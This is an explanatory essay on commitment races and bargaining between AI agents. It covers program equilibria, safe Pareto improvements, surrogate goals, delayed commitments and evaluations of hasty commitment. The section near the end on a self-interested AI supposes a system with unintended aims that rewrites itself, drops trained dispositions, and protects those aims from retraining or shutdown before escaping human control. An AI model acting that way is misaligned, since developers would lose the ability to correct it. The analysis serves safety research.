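This answers Kokotajlo's worry that agents will commit before they have time to think, but the agents would still choose without knowing each other's demands. The post predicts that superintelligent systems will guess those demands well, and proposes graduated penalties so that small errors do little damage. Its author later became less confident, partly because a system might picture its counterpart accurately without meaning to.

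The author also found a possible flaw in the argument. A system loses nothing by resolving to yield to any counterpart that committed without foreseeing this, since the resolve cannot have encouraged the commitment. But if everyone yields to such counterparts, an agent that commits without much thought may win after all.

### Updateless agents and fair demands

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, even after learning facts that would tempt it to deviate. Such an agent might seem to have no need to commit first, because if it learns that its counterpart has committed to 70, it can still respond the way it would have wanted to commit to responding before it knew.

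Kokotajlo sees becoming updateless as part of the problem, since it is like making many commitments at once. An agent has a reason to become updateless before it learns much about others, and it must decide how long to think first. When Kokotajlo first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad that he could not bind himself to that resolution.

DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* separates two problems that updatelessness might solve. An agent may make a foolish commitment because it overlooked something, such as another reasonable standard of fairness. It can correct that mistake if it remains willing to do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have chosen. But it may also commit to 70 after careful thought, because it expects its counterpart to yield.

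Two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. When *c* is 50, each will stand firm if it originally thought the other less than 20% likely to do so. If both thought so, they will fight, and by design neither will let what it has since learned about the other change its mind. They could avoid this if they had started from the same beliefs and reasoned in the same way, but they may not have.

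Many people who write about these problems expect capable agents to settle on asking for a fair share and rejecting unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. DiGiovanni accepts in *Responses* that this works if nearly everyone does it, and expects unfair demands to be the exception, since a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. But one agent's fairness doesn't ensure that its counterpart will be fair too. The counterpart might refuse to adjust its demand for the same reason the agent does, so that others can't exploit it.

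Capable agents also may not all reason alike. Agents may enter high-stakes bargains before they become very capable. Two agents that accept the same theory of rational choice may still model a problem differently or notice different evidence. The bargaining habits that work best also depend on whom an agent bargains with, so agents with different histories may learn different ones.

Experimental evidence supports the optimists. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of participants bargained over 12 euros. A proposer suggested a division, and a responder could reject it. Rejection left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one version, both could first commit simultaneously to the least they would accept.

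Self-interested responders should have committed to 10 euros. Proposers should not have committed, since a proposer who waits can offer what the responder insists on and keep the rest. Instead, most participants in both roles committed to an even split. In the later rounds, pairs who could commit lost almost none of the money to disagreement, while pairs who could not commit continued to lose some.

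So two parties that can both commit first don't have to clash, even when neither knows what the other has done. But the participants, like those in Copenhagen, could settle on an even split, and Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain their behaviour. A purely self-interested agent has neither motive, so it would ask for half only if it expected its counterpart to insist on half.

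### What slows a race

An agent has less reason to race to commit if its counterpart is unlikely to concede. Suppose the agent is certain that its counterpart will wait, so both can wait and the agent will get 50 units. If the counterpart concedes to a commitment with probability *r* and otherwise holds out for 50, committing to 70 is worth 70*r* − (1 − *r*)*c*. This exceeds 50 only if *r* is above (50 + *c*)/(70 + *c*), which is 71% when *c* is 0 and 83% when *c* is 50. When *c* is 50, committing first is therefore no better than waiting if one in six counterparts would refuse.

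Once the agent has committed, a self-interested counterpart has no reason to refuse, unless refusing now will deter later demands. In a single bargain there are no later demands to deter, so the counterpart has to commit to refusing before the agent commits, as Bob would have to with Alice. That can lead to another race to commit first.

High conflict costs also discourage commitment, which makes conflict rarer among parties that judge each other well. But they leave less room for error, and conflict does much more damage when parties misjudge each other. When *c* is 450, the break-even point in the commit-or-wait game is a 4% chance that the other side commits. Two parties that each estimate this chance at 3% will both commit, and each will lose 450 units, nine times as much as when *c* is 50.

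Fast verification prevents clashes, as the example with random dates showed, but it also makes moving first more rewarding. In that example, a side that can commit on the first day averages 10 units if verification takes 50 days and almost 69 if it takes one day. Parties might respond by spending more to be ready early.

Verification does more to slow the race to commit if the parties use it to make a deal. Suppose they can sign a binding even split as soon as each has verified that the other is still uncommitted. If verification takes one day, there is only a 2% chance that either party becomes able to commit before they sign. If it takes 50 days, the chance is 75%, and a party that expects the other to commit in that time has little reason to hold back.

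## Commitments that keep some flexibility

An agent can commit early and keep some flexibility by making a conditional commitment, a binding rule under which its demand depends on facts about the counterpart. In the earlier mixture, a share *r* of counterparts are responsive and the rest are fixed. If the agent commits early to demanding 70 from responsive counterparts and to making the best demand against each fixed one, it averages 70*r* + 48(1 − *r*). This equals the average for the agent described earlier that could find out which kind it faced before either side committed.

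For the rule to work, the agent must distinguish fixed counterparts from responsive ones, and responsive counterparts must learn of the rule in time. Even then, the rule rewards counterparts for making themselves fixed. A responsive counterpart gets 30 units under the rule, but if it first commits irrevocably to 70, the agent concedes and the counterpart gets 70. If every responsive counterpart does this, the agent gets only 30 from each, the same as it would have got by waiting. An unconditional commitment to 50 doesn't create this incentive, because a counterpart that fixes itself at 70 then gets nothing.

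The agent can remove the reward for fixing a demand by sometimes refusing to concede. Suppose it refuses a fixed demand of 70 four times in seven and a fixed demand of 50 two times in five. A responsive counterpart that fixes its demand at either figure then averages 30 units, no more than it gets by giving way. But the agent can't tell which counterparts were fixed all along, so it has conflicts with some of those too, and its average from fixed counterparts falls from 48 to about 33.

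| Share of responsive counterparts | 20% | 45% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best of waiting, committing to 50 and committing to 70** | 44.4 | 41.8 | 53.2 |
| **Flexible rule, if nobody exploits it** | 52.4 | 57.9 | 63.4 |
| **Flexible rule, if all responsive counterparts fix themselves at 70** | 44.4 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| **Flexible rule with refusals** | 40.3 | 49.6 | 58.9 |

With refusals, the rule is better than waiting when *r* is above about 27%. But refusals deter only counterparts that learn of them before fixing their own demands, so the agent still has a reason to commit early.

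The program mentioned earlier, which lowers Bob's demand whenever the two demands clash, has a similar flaw. As DiGiovanni points out, it gives Alice a reason to demand more, so Bob may prefer a program that never yields, despite the risk.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the standard account of what such programs can achieve. Each player submits a program that can read the text of the others before choosing an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that chooses the friendly action if the other program has the same text and the aggressive action if it does not. With Myerson's payoffs, each player then gets 30. Neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then choose the aggressive action and the player who switched would get at most 20.

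Some ordinary commitments also depend on what others do. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match their competitors' prices. These promises remove the reason to undercut and can keep prices at the monopoly level. A legal contract is another example, since each side's commitment to honour it depends on the other's.

Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the 100-unit example, a counterpart that demands 70 can hold the agent to 30 but no lower. Programs can therefore support 70 to 30, 50 to 50 and 30 to 70, and even the wasteful outcome in which each side gets 30. So they solve the Prisoner's Dilemma but not the bargaining problem. If one side submits a program for an even split and the other submits one for 70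 to 30, each program demands 70 as punishment because the texts differ, and both sides get 0.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, because a program that compares texts will punish a counterpart that behaves identically but is worded differently. They instead study programs that run their opponents' programs, and so respond the same way to any two that behave alike. This makes cooperation more robust, but the two sides can still prefer different deals.

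Bargainers that can read each other's programs may still fail to reach a deal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses those figures, and a third is worth 1 to each. Without an agreement, both get 0. Each principal thinks the other's program will probably insist on its own favourite slot but yield to any program that always insists on a different one. To exploit that expected flexibility, each chooses a program that always insists on its own favourite. Neither program yields, so the principals never meet.

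### Ruling out only some demands

The agent can also keep some flexibility without judging what kind of counterpart it faces. Suppose it gives up only the option of demanding 30, then waits and chooses between 50 and 70. A responsive counterpart sees that demanding 70 would lead to conflict, so it demands 50 and the agent gets 50. Against fixed counterparts, the agent gets 70, 50 or 0, which averages 39. Its overall average is 39 + 11*r*.

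Committing only to refuse 30 is better than committing to 50 whenever some counterparts are fixed, because the agent can still take 70 from those that ask for only 30. It is also better than waiting when *r* is above about 31%, and better than committing to 70 when *r* is below about 56%. By comparison, committing to 50 was better than both waiting and committing to 70 only when *r* was between 39% and 51%. A counterpart gains nothing by fixing itself at 70, and it needs to verify only that the agent can no longer accept 30.

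In *Bilateral commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) study games in which both players can gradually rule out some of their actions before choosing among the rest. They find that the number of rounds does not affect which outcomes the players can reach. In some games, the players can reach an outcome that both prefer to every Nash equilibrium of the original game. An earlier version of the paper adds that these outcomes are inefficient except in special cases, so some other outcome would be better still for both.

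*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) analyzes two-stage games in which players first commit to a subset of their strategies and then play using only that subset. Being able to commit this way can lead to efficient play even in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, where self-interested players would otherwise defect in every round.

Players who could commit to a single action often keep several open so that they can credibly threaten to punish a player who deviates, according to *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024). The paper itself studies leaders who cannot choose freely what to rule out, and shows that such a leader can do worse than if it had moved at the same time as its rival.

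In one example, two firms would each produce 5/11 of a unit if they chose at the same time. But one firm must first restrict itself either to outputs between 1/8 and 1/3 or to all other outputs. If it picks the second option, its rival may expect it to produce only 1/8 and produce so much itself that 1/8 is the firm's best remaining choice. To avoid this, the firm picks the first option and produces 1/3, which earns it about a third less than simultaneous choice would. An agent that does not have to rule anything out can always avoid this loss.

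### Making conflict less harmful

A commitment can also leave the demands alone and change what happens when they conflict. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced a general idea of this kind in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. They considered players who delegate a game to representatives, and asked how the players could jointly change the representatives' instructions without making any player worse off.

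Simulated conflict is one example of a commitment that keeps some flexibility. Two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory can bargain exactly as before but agree to replace any war with a lottery. If one country would have won the war 60% of the time, it gets a 60% chance of the territory. Neither country's chance of getting the territory changes, and both avoid the destruction.

The two sides don't have to agree on a fair division, or on who would have won the negotiation. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows why this matters with a game of Chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin over who swerves. Even a driver who expects to lose might pretend otherwise to get a better deal.

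In their version, a crash is worth −9 to each driver, a lone swerver gets 1 while the other driver gets 5, and each gets 3 if both swerve. One driver also has an extra action that gives the other 8 and itself 0. No self-interested driver would choose this action alone, but the two can agree to use it and share the gain. With such agreements, they can replace every payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5:

| | Original payoff to each driver | New payoff to each driver |
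|---|---|---|
| **Both keep going** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **First keeps going, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **First swerves, second keeps going** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

No driver loses in any outcome. In both games, a driver should keep going only if she thinks there is less than a one-in-six chance that the other driver will keep going too. The change doesn't affect the choices the drivers face, so they should play the new game as they would have played the old one.

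A surrogate goal reduces the harm from threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob gives the AI agent that decides for him the surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $100, which it cares about as much as preventing the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and is just as likely to make Bob's agent give in, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

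Alice must believe that the agent really cares about burned money. She also needs a reason to prefer the harmless threat, so Bob might make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful one. The drawback is that this changes how the agent treats a counterpart that ignores the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build such agents from language models and tested them on 101 scenarios. Training a model on examples worked much better than simply instructing it to adopt the surrogate goal. So did having a model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation in a fresh session. The fresh session matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. The translation method also had the fewest side effects. The experiments show that models can be made to treat the two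 threats alike, but they don't test whether a real counterpart would believe that the models do this.

### Renegotiation without rewarding high demands

Bob's yielding program failed because Alice could profit by demanding more from it. A renegotiation program avoids this by starting with Bob's ordinary program and working out what both sides would have demanded without renegotiation. If those demands clash, each side proposes an outcome better than conflict. If the proposals match, both sides accept that outcome. Otherwise, they keep their original demands.

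Suppose Bob's ordinary program demands 50, and both sides propose taking 30 each instead of fighting. If Alice would have demanded 70 even against that program, both get 30. If she would have demanded 50 against it but demands 70 because Bob is willing to renegotiate, she disqualifies herself from that deal and they fight. DiGiovanni distinguishes these two cases and adds that a renegotiation program doesn't have to lower its demand at all.

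The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between AI systems, gives a starker example in its research agenda. Two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If both are renegotiators, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then tries to take over without using a doomsday device.

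Two agents that want to renegotiate may still propose different improvements. One might want a lottery based on each side's chance of winning a war, while the other wants even odds. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each agent's program propose a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on how the other program chooses its own set. If the sets overlap, the programs pick an efficient outcome from the overlap.

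Under certain assumptions, each party provably does at least as well by its own estimate if it adds particular outcomes to its set. If both do so, each gets at least what it would get in its least favourite efficient deal, however harmful conflict would have been. In the 100-unit example, that minimum is 30 units each, which is what a party gets by conceding to a demand of 70.

A party can safely offer this much because it gives the counterpart no more than the counterpart could have got by conceding in full. A more generous offer might encourage the counterpart to hold out for it, which is why the proof doesn't extend to a higher floor. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plainer account of the result, describes a party that is almost sure its counterpart will fall back on the outcome the party likes best. Such a party has no reason to offer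 anything more generous.

A floor like this can greatly reduce the value of waiting. In the first example with fixed counterparts, suppose they would all renegotiate to 30 each after a clash. Committing to 50 then yields 44 units instead of 35, which cuts the value of waiting from 13 to 4.

But an agent that expects the floor to protect it may demand more. Suppose each side loses 50 units in a conflict. Without the floor, committing to 50 yields only 20 on average, so an agent that had to commit early would demand 30. With the floor, it would demand 50. A counterpart that demands 70 would get all 70 without the floor but only 30 with it, so it would prefer that there were no floor.

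The Center on Long-Term Risk asks what an agent must show before its counterpart will take part. One condition is participation independence, under which the agent demands the same amount as if the counterpart had not taken part. A stricter condition is foreknowledge independence, under which the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the counterpart would not take part. An agent that demands 50 from everyone because it expects the floor to protect it meets the first condition but not the second. The Center hasn't settled whether the second is necessary.

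The proof also depends on strong assumptions. The parties must know each other's payoffs, be able to read each other's programs exactly, and commit independently. Each must be sure that the counterpart won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. They must also choose to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way. The assumption about punishment is plausible if bargaining harder would disqualify the counterpart from the better outcome. But a counterpart that never renegotiates might still bargain harder against anyone known to renegotiate.

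The Center on Long-Term Risk also says the published procedure needs repair. It offers the floor unconditionally to anyone who uses a program of the right type, which again gives counterparts little reason not to bargain aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but the Center has not yet confirmed it formally. I think the result is good evidence that parties can make conflict less harmful without rewarding aggression, but much weaker evidence that bargainers who commit at different times will do so.

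### Why some flexible commitments may have to come early

An agent that waits may lose the chance to adopt a surrogate goal. If it adopts the goal before setting its demands, it has a reason to moderate them, because it cares about the threats they might provoke. If it sets its demands first, knowing it will later deflect any threats, it has less reason for restraint. Its counterpart may suspect this and refuse to cooperate. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

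Renegotiation may also be sensitive to timing. Its proof assumes independent commitments, and if the incentives are weaker when one side moves first, waiting could leave an agent's counterpart with no reason to take part. Unpublished work by the Center suggests that the main argument holds without assuming independence, but the Center hasn't checked the details.

An agent can also lose these options because of a precaution someone else took. Suppose AI developers forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal to prevent further harm. The developers could have kept this option open with a narrow exception allowing surrogate goals when nobody is left to approve them.

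The option value calculated earlier assumes that an agent that waits can still do everything it could have done at the start. In these cases it can't, so a better comparison subtracts the expected value of lost opportunities from the value of waiting. If waiting is worth 13 units but carries a 40% chance of losing an arrangement worth 40, the expected loss is 16 units, and the agent should commit to the arrangement first and keep its demand open if it can.

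The Center warns that a general habit of delay could therefore backfire. Its agenda focuses on specific mistakes, such as committing irrevocably without considering a more robust alternative.

### Commitments that bind only after a delay

Another proposal would add a fixed delay before commitments become binding. Parties would register each commitment with a shared institution or computer network and could withdraw it until the delay ended.

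Before the delay ends, each party submits its final decision in a code that others can't read yet but can check later. A party may make its decision depend on the other side's only if its own commitment becomes binding later. The protocol lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment, to stop parties from making their commitments credible too soon.

Suppose Alice commits to 70 at one second past noon, and Bob, who hasn't yet seen this, commits to 70 a second later. If commitments become binding only after a minute, both have time to notice the clash. Bob can then submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. If she keeps hers, his lapses and he takes 30. If the commitments had been irrevocable from the start, both would have got nothing.

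Under an optional further rule, Bob can let Alice's decision depend on a new offer from him, even though her commitment becomes binding first. If he finds a deal they both prefer, Alice can give up her demand without risking that he then breaks his promise.

The protocol doesn't eliminate the race to commit, because the side that registers first still has the advantage. It is meant to limit the parties to one race at the beginning, so that they can think afterwards. But if the first side gets 70 and the second gets 30, a party with an even chance of being first would give up as much as 20 units to be certain of it. If each gave up 20, neither would be more likely to be first, and each would average 30, which it could have had by conceding from the start.

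The rules could also start a second race, this one to submit coded decisions, because a party that submits immediately may seem less likely to withdraw. One remedy is to forbid submissions during the first part of the delay.

Two other problems are harder to solve. The second party can stand firm anyway, hoping the first will back down. Parties can also make commitments outside the protocol, where no delay applies, so the protocol needs wide adoption and perhaps penalties for outside commitments. Parties may be more willing to accept the protocol before they know who would win the race to commit first without it.

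### Correcting a commitment after missing a possibility

An early commitment can also be a mistake because the agent never thought of a certain kind of counterpart. An ordinary updateless agent keeps following its original policy even if that policy overlooked such a counterpart. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness*, published in 2023, proposes a more flexible version. When an agent conceives of a possibility it had missed, it works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the start. It then follows the policy that would have been best at the start, given that probability.

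The agent changes its policy only when its original list of possibilities turns out to be incomplete, unlike in ordinary learning, where an agent revises its policy after finding out which of several known possibilities is true.

The Center illustrates this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that moves first and knows exactly how she will respond to each of its moves. Alice gets 0 if it swerves and she keeps going, −1 if it keeps going and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor swerves if her policy is never to yield and keeps going if she would yield. Her policy therefore influences the predictor's move even though she moves second.

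Now suppose the predictor has probability *p* of being a type that never yields, whatever Alice's policy. If Alice never yields either, she gets 0 against an ordinary predictor and −10 against this type, for an average of −10*p*. If she yields whenever the predictor keeps going, she gets −1 against both, so yielding is better when *p* is above 1/10.

Suppose Alice initially thinks all predictors are ordinary and resolves never to yield. She then sees the predictor keep going, which she had thought impossible, and realizes that some predictors may never yield. If she ignores this possibility, she will crash into any predictor of that type. An open-minded Alice might decide she should have considered the two types equally likely from the start. With those odds, never yielding would have been worth −5 on average and yielding −1, so she yields.

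An ordinary predictor can exploit this. It foresees that if it keeps going, Alice will think of the other type and swerve. So it keeps going, and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, it would have swerved and she would have got 0.

The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts this risk because yielding is still the best policy given the probabilities Alice now endorses. Being open-minded loses her 1 unit against an ordinary predictor but saves her 9 against one that never yields. On average, the saving outweighs the loss whenever *p* is above 1/10, which is exactly when she would choose to yield.

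The Center also describes an alternative in which an agent is open-minded except when that would let someone exploit it. In this example, Alice would go back to never yielding and would crash into every unyielding predictor. The Center thinks this version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

Open-mindedness doesn't end commitment races, because a counterpart can still choose which possibilities to bring to an agent's attention. But the counterpart can only move the agent towards a policy the agent would have wanted if it had considered those possibilities from the start. The counterpart gains nothing by raising a possibility that the agent would have given a probability below 1/10.

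Estimating *p* is harder if counterparts can choose their type. A counterpart that learns Alice will yield may decide never to yield itself, much as the flexible rule at the start encouraged counterparts to fix their demands. Alice should allow for this when she chooses her policy. Closed-minded agents may also be easier to predict, which would make closed-mindedness a more effective commitment and could give an open-minded agent a selfish reason to become closed-minded.

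## Would a self-interested AI keep a disposition to wait?

So far the agent has decided what to do in each bargain separately. An AI system might instead have a disposition, a settled way of behaving across all bargains. Suppose developers train an AI to avoid making irrevocable demands early. The training works, but the AI also has aims they did not intend, and it later becomes able to rewrite itself. It now values waiting only if waiting furthers those aims.

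### Why developers might care

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden discusses AI systems that gain power even though people failed to give them the aims they intended. Some of these systems would still be better than others. They might have to deal with humans who still have some chance of prevailing, with other AI systems, or with distant aliens. Certain dispositions would benefit those others at little loss to the AI itself. Finnveden's examples include having no spite and valuing extra resources less the more one already has. A disposition to wait isn't among them, but it could serve the same purpose by preventing destructive conflicts.

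Such traits might also be easier to instil than obedience to human correction. But Finnveden doubts that fine-tuning on familiar situations will carry over to strange ones where people have lost control. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* discusses another objection, that competitive pressure will erase any character that developers choose today. Both worries would matter less if the AI had its own reasons to keep the disposition.

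### The case for keeping it

An agent can usually commit after waiting, but it cannot undo a commitment. The AI knows least about its counterparts and its own best strategy at the beginning. If it discards its disposition to wait, it may be unable to get it back. These three premises suggest that it should keep the disposition at least until it knows more. The first premise comes from work on irreversible choices like Arrow and Fisher's, and the other two draw on research about AI bargaining. The combined argument is an inference from these sources and does not appear in any of them.

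The asymmetry is weaker than it sounds, because a late commitment may no longer influence anyone. In the earlier mixture, 45% of counterparts are responsive. If the AI waits until it knows which kind it faces, it can still commit first against a responsive counterpart that has not yet committed, and get 70 units. If the responsive counterpart has already committed, the AI gets 30. If *h* is the probability that the AI can still commit first, waiting averages 39.9 + 18*h* units, compared with 41.8 for immediately committing to 50, so waiting is better when *h* is above about 10%. When 70% of counterparts are responsive, *h* has to be above about 64%.

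A better reason for caution is that committing hastily can leave the AI much worse off than waiting needlessly. Suppose the AI loses 50 units in a conflict. If it believes that 70% of counterparts are responsive when only 20% are, it will commit to 70 and lose 6.8 units on average, when waiting would have earned it 44.4. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will wait and earn 35.4 on average, when committing to 70 would have earned it 41.2. The hasty mistake leaves it about 51 units worse off, and the slow one about 6. This gap depends on conflict being destructive. If conflict only left the AI with nothing, the hasty mistake would leave it about 19 units worse off, and the slow one about 18.

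The premise about early ignorance is the most secure. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the earlier an agent commits, the less time it has to consider what is relevant, such as what its counterparts might think is fair. The agent's starting probabilities may also be arbitrary, or rest on principles it would reject on reflection.

This ignorance is a reason for the AI to keep its general strategy open, but not necessarily to wait in every bargain. Suppose conflict is worth 0 again, the AI expects a long series of bargains, and it thinks the share of responsive counterparts is equally likely to be 20% or 70%. If it has to choose one approach for the whole series, it should always commit to 50, which averages 41.8. If it can learn the share first, it will wait in one case and commit to 70 in the other, which averages 48.8. But it could also commit to 50 in the first few bargains,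 see how its counterparts respond, and then change its approach, since each commitment would bind it only in a single bargain.

The third premise holds only in some cases. An AI that can delete a disposition can usually restore it, unless it has since made an irrevocable demand or no longer wants to go back. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, expect preferences to be more stable than other parts of an agent's behaviour, because agents generally work to preserve them. An AI that came to value firmness for its own sake would probably stay that way, while one that merely stopped waiting could start waiting again at any time before its first binding demand.

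The distinction between a preference and a strategy also matters for the original disposition. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer modest but likely payments to long shots at enormous ones. In its main example, an AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of ruling the universe. The paper argues that such an AI would have little reason to abandon this preference on reflection. The preference looks unwise to people, but it is consistent, so nobody could use a series of trades to guarantee that the AI loses.

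That defence doesn't protect a disposition to wait if the AI waits only as a strategy. An AI that wants as many units as possible will stop waiting once it expects to get more by committing. Developers could try to make it dislike irrevocable demands in themselves, and it might then keep the disposition even when that gets it fewer units, but it would no longer be purely self-interested.

### The case for dropping it

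A counterpart that knows the AI will wait has a reason to commit first. Here, each side in the commit-or-wait game loses 50 units if both commit. The table shows the AI's average payoff when the counterpart knows the AI's policy but not what the AI will do on this occasion.

| The AI's policy | Against a counterpart that chooses its best reply | Against an AI with the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Never commit first** | 30 | 50 |
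| **Commit first just over 20% of the time** | 54 | 46 |
| **Always commit first** | 70 | −50 |

An AI that never commits first does well only against others like it. If it commits slightly more than one time in five, a self-interested counterpart does better by waiting, and the AI's average payoff rises from 30 to 54. Always committing exploits such a counterpart even more, but it is disastrous against another AI that always commits.

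Macé and colleagues consider a similar worry, that rivals might offer worse deals to AI systems that have been made less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small because rivals may not know enough about what shaped the AI's preferences, or may have made commitments that don't depend on those preferences. Both points also apply to waiting, but the first is less reassuring when AI systems can inspect each other, since a counterpart that can verify the AI's commitments may well be able to verify its reluctance to make any.

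The AI could also do without a disposition and work out in each bargain whether waiting is worthwhile. If it never miscalculated and nobody could see how it made decisions, a disposition would add nothing. A disposition to wait gives some protection to an AI that does miscalculate, particularly when conflict is destructive. A visible disposition can also reassure a counterpart that is willing to wait. Two AI systems that could verify each other's restraint would get 50 each, instead of the 46 they average in the game's symmetric equilibrium. To get this benefit, though, the AI needs to wait only when it can verify that its counterpart will too.

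The Center on Long-Term Risk's work on open-minded agents, which revise a policy after thinking of a possibility they had missed, offers a further test. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks such an agent would want to become closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent believes that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse.
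- Others respond differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents.

The Center doesn't apply these conditions to waiting, but they apply fairly well. The computation needed to find out about each counterpart is a reason to stop waiting in small, frequent bargains, where it might use up most of the gain. It matters much less when the stakes are high.

The second condition is more of a problem for an AI with unintended aims, because its developers might retrain it while it waits. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that an AI that openly pursued such aims before escaping human control would soon face modification or shutdown. Such an AI has a reason to protect its aims early, but that gives it little reason to lock in a demand for 70 units in a future bargain. An unusual binding demand might also lead its developers to examine it more closely.

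The table shows that the third condition is the most serious. It is also the most likely to hold between advanced AI systems, if they can read each other well enough to make credible commitments.

### A default or a strict rule

A self-interested AI would therefore probably discard a strict rule against committing early, at least if its rivals could see the rule. It has better reasons to keep a default of waiting, with exceptions that its counterparts know about.

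The AI could make one exception to waiting and rule out the worst terms in advance, for instance by giving up only the option of accepting 30. Because this commitment is also irrevocable, the AI should make it only when it expects enough responsive counterparts.

Another exception would cover safe Pareto improvements, which make conflict less harmful without changing anyone's demands, because some of these improvements may have to come before any other commitment. The AI would also want to be able to sign joint agreements that depend on shared uncertainty. In Forethought's example, two people would value money differently depending on the answer to an open moral question. They can agree that one will pay the other once an arbiter settles the question, but only before they know the answer. A strict rule against early commitment would forbid this deal, even though neither side is imposing a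 demand on the other.

An AI that wants to commit may persuade itself that an exception to waiting applies. If the AI could commit whenever committing looked better, the default of waiting would have no effect. The AI is more likely to benefit from exceptions that depend on facts it can check, such as whether the other side has signed or when an offer expires. An exception that depends on how the counterpart will react relies on the estimate the AI is most likely to get wrong early on. The first exception has this weakness, so it needs a high standard of evidence.

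### Training and testing for hasty commitment

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects developers to have incentives to build systems that can make credible commitments. It calls this ability "dual-use" because it helps parties cooperate but also creates new risks. Developers would therefore benefit from knowing whether their models commit too quickly.

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk set out a plan to test this, focusing on commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. One test would check whether models endorse such commitments, including when a user asks for them. Another would give a model a high-stakes decision, with the time and tools to investigate alternatives, and check whether it commits without investigating them. The Center also wants to find out whether models are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute.

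The tests would start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and finally to more realistic simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy. The Center would share clear failures with safety teams at AI companies. It also plans to try simple remedies, such as giving a model reading material on safe Pareto improvements before it decides. It has informally found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of background material.

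It warns that such interventions could have harmful side effects, such as making models "excessively delay commitments" that would have supported safe Pareto improvements. It also says that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that it is unclear how much can be learned about future models from today's.

This work is at an early stage. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the group has posted a brief account of its first tests and that limited staff capacity is slowing the work. DiGiovanni's guide for collaborators, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior & reasoning*, describes a workflow, next steps and a rough standard for what counts as a clear failure.

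Even a model that passed such tests might later discard its disposition to wait. Finnveden suggests testing whether language models try to preserve surrogate goals when they modify themselves or design future systems, and researchers could run the same experiment on a disposition to wait. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training models on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. Researchers could adapt this proposal to bargaining, since a model trained to wait in small bargains could face much larger ones.

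Neither test would show what an AI does once it is really free of human control. Macé and colleagues explain what would have to be true for early training to matter that far ahead. If an AI's final goals depend on the path its training took, developers would have to be able to predict which motives form early and how those motives shape the final goals. If the path makes little difference, developers would have to rely on the training objective and on the AI applying what it learned as intended in new situations.

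### Experiments with language models

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a language model would commit to a demand immediately or wait to learn about its counterpart. Several recent studies test parts of that choice.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes Chicken, a version of Chicken in which crashing is worse, and a demand game over 100 tokens much like the 100-unit example. But in all three, both players choose at the same time and neither can commit first. Players can send messages in a separate game, but the messages aren't binding.

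*GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes binding commitments, but only by the model's counterpart. In some prompts, the counterpart has signed a contract with independent monitoring and large penalties, while in others it has only stated an intention. These prompts can show how a model responds to a commitment, but not whether it would make one.

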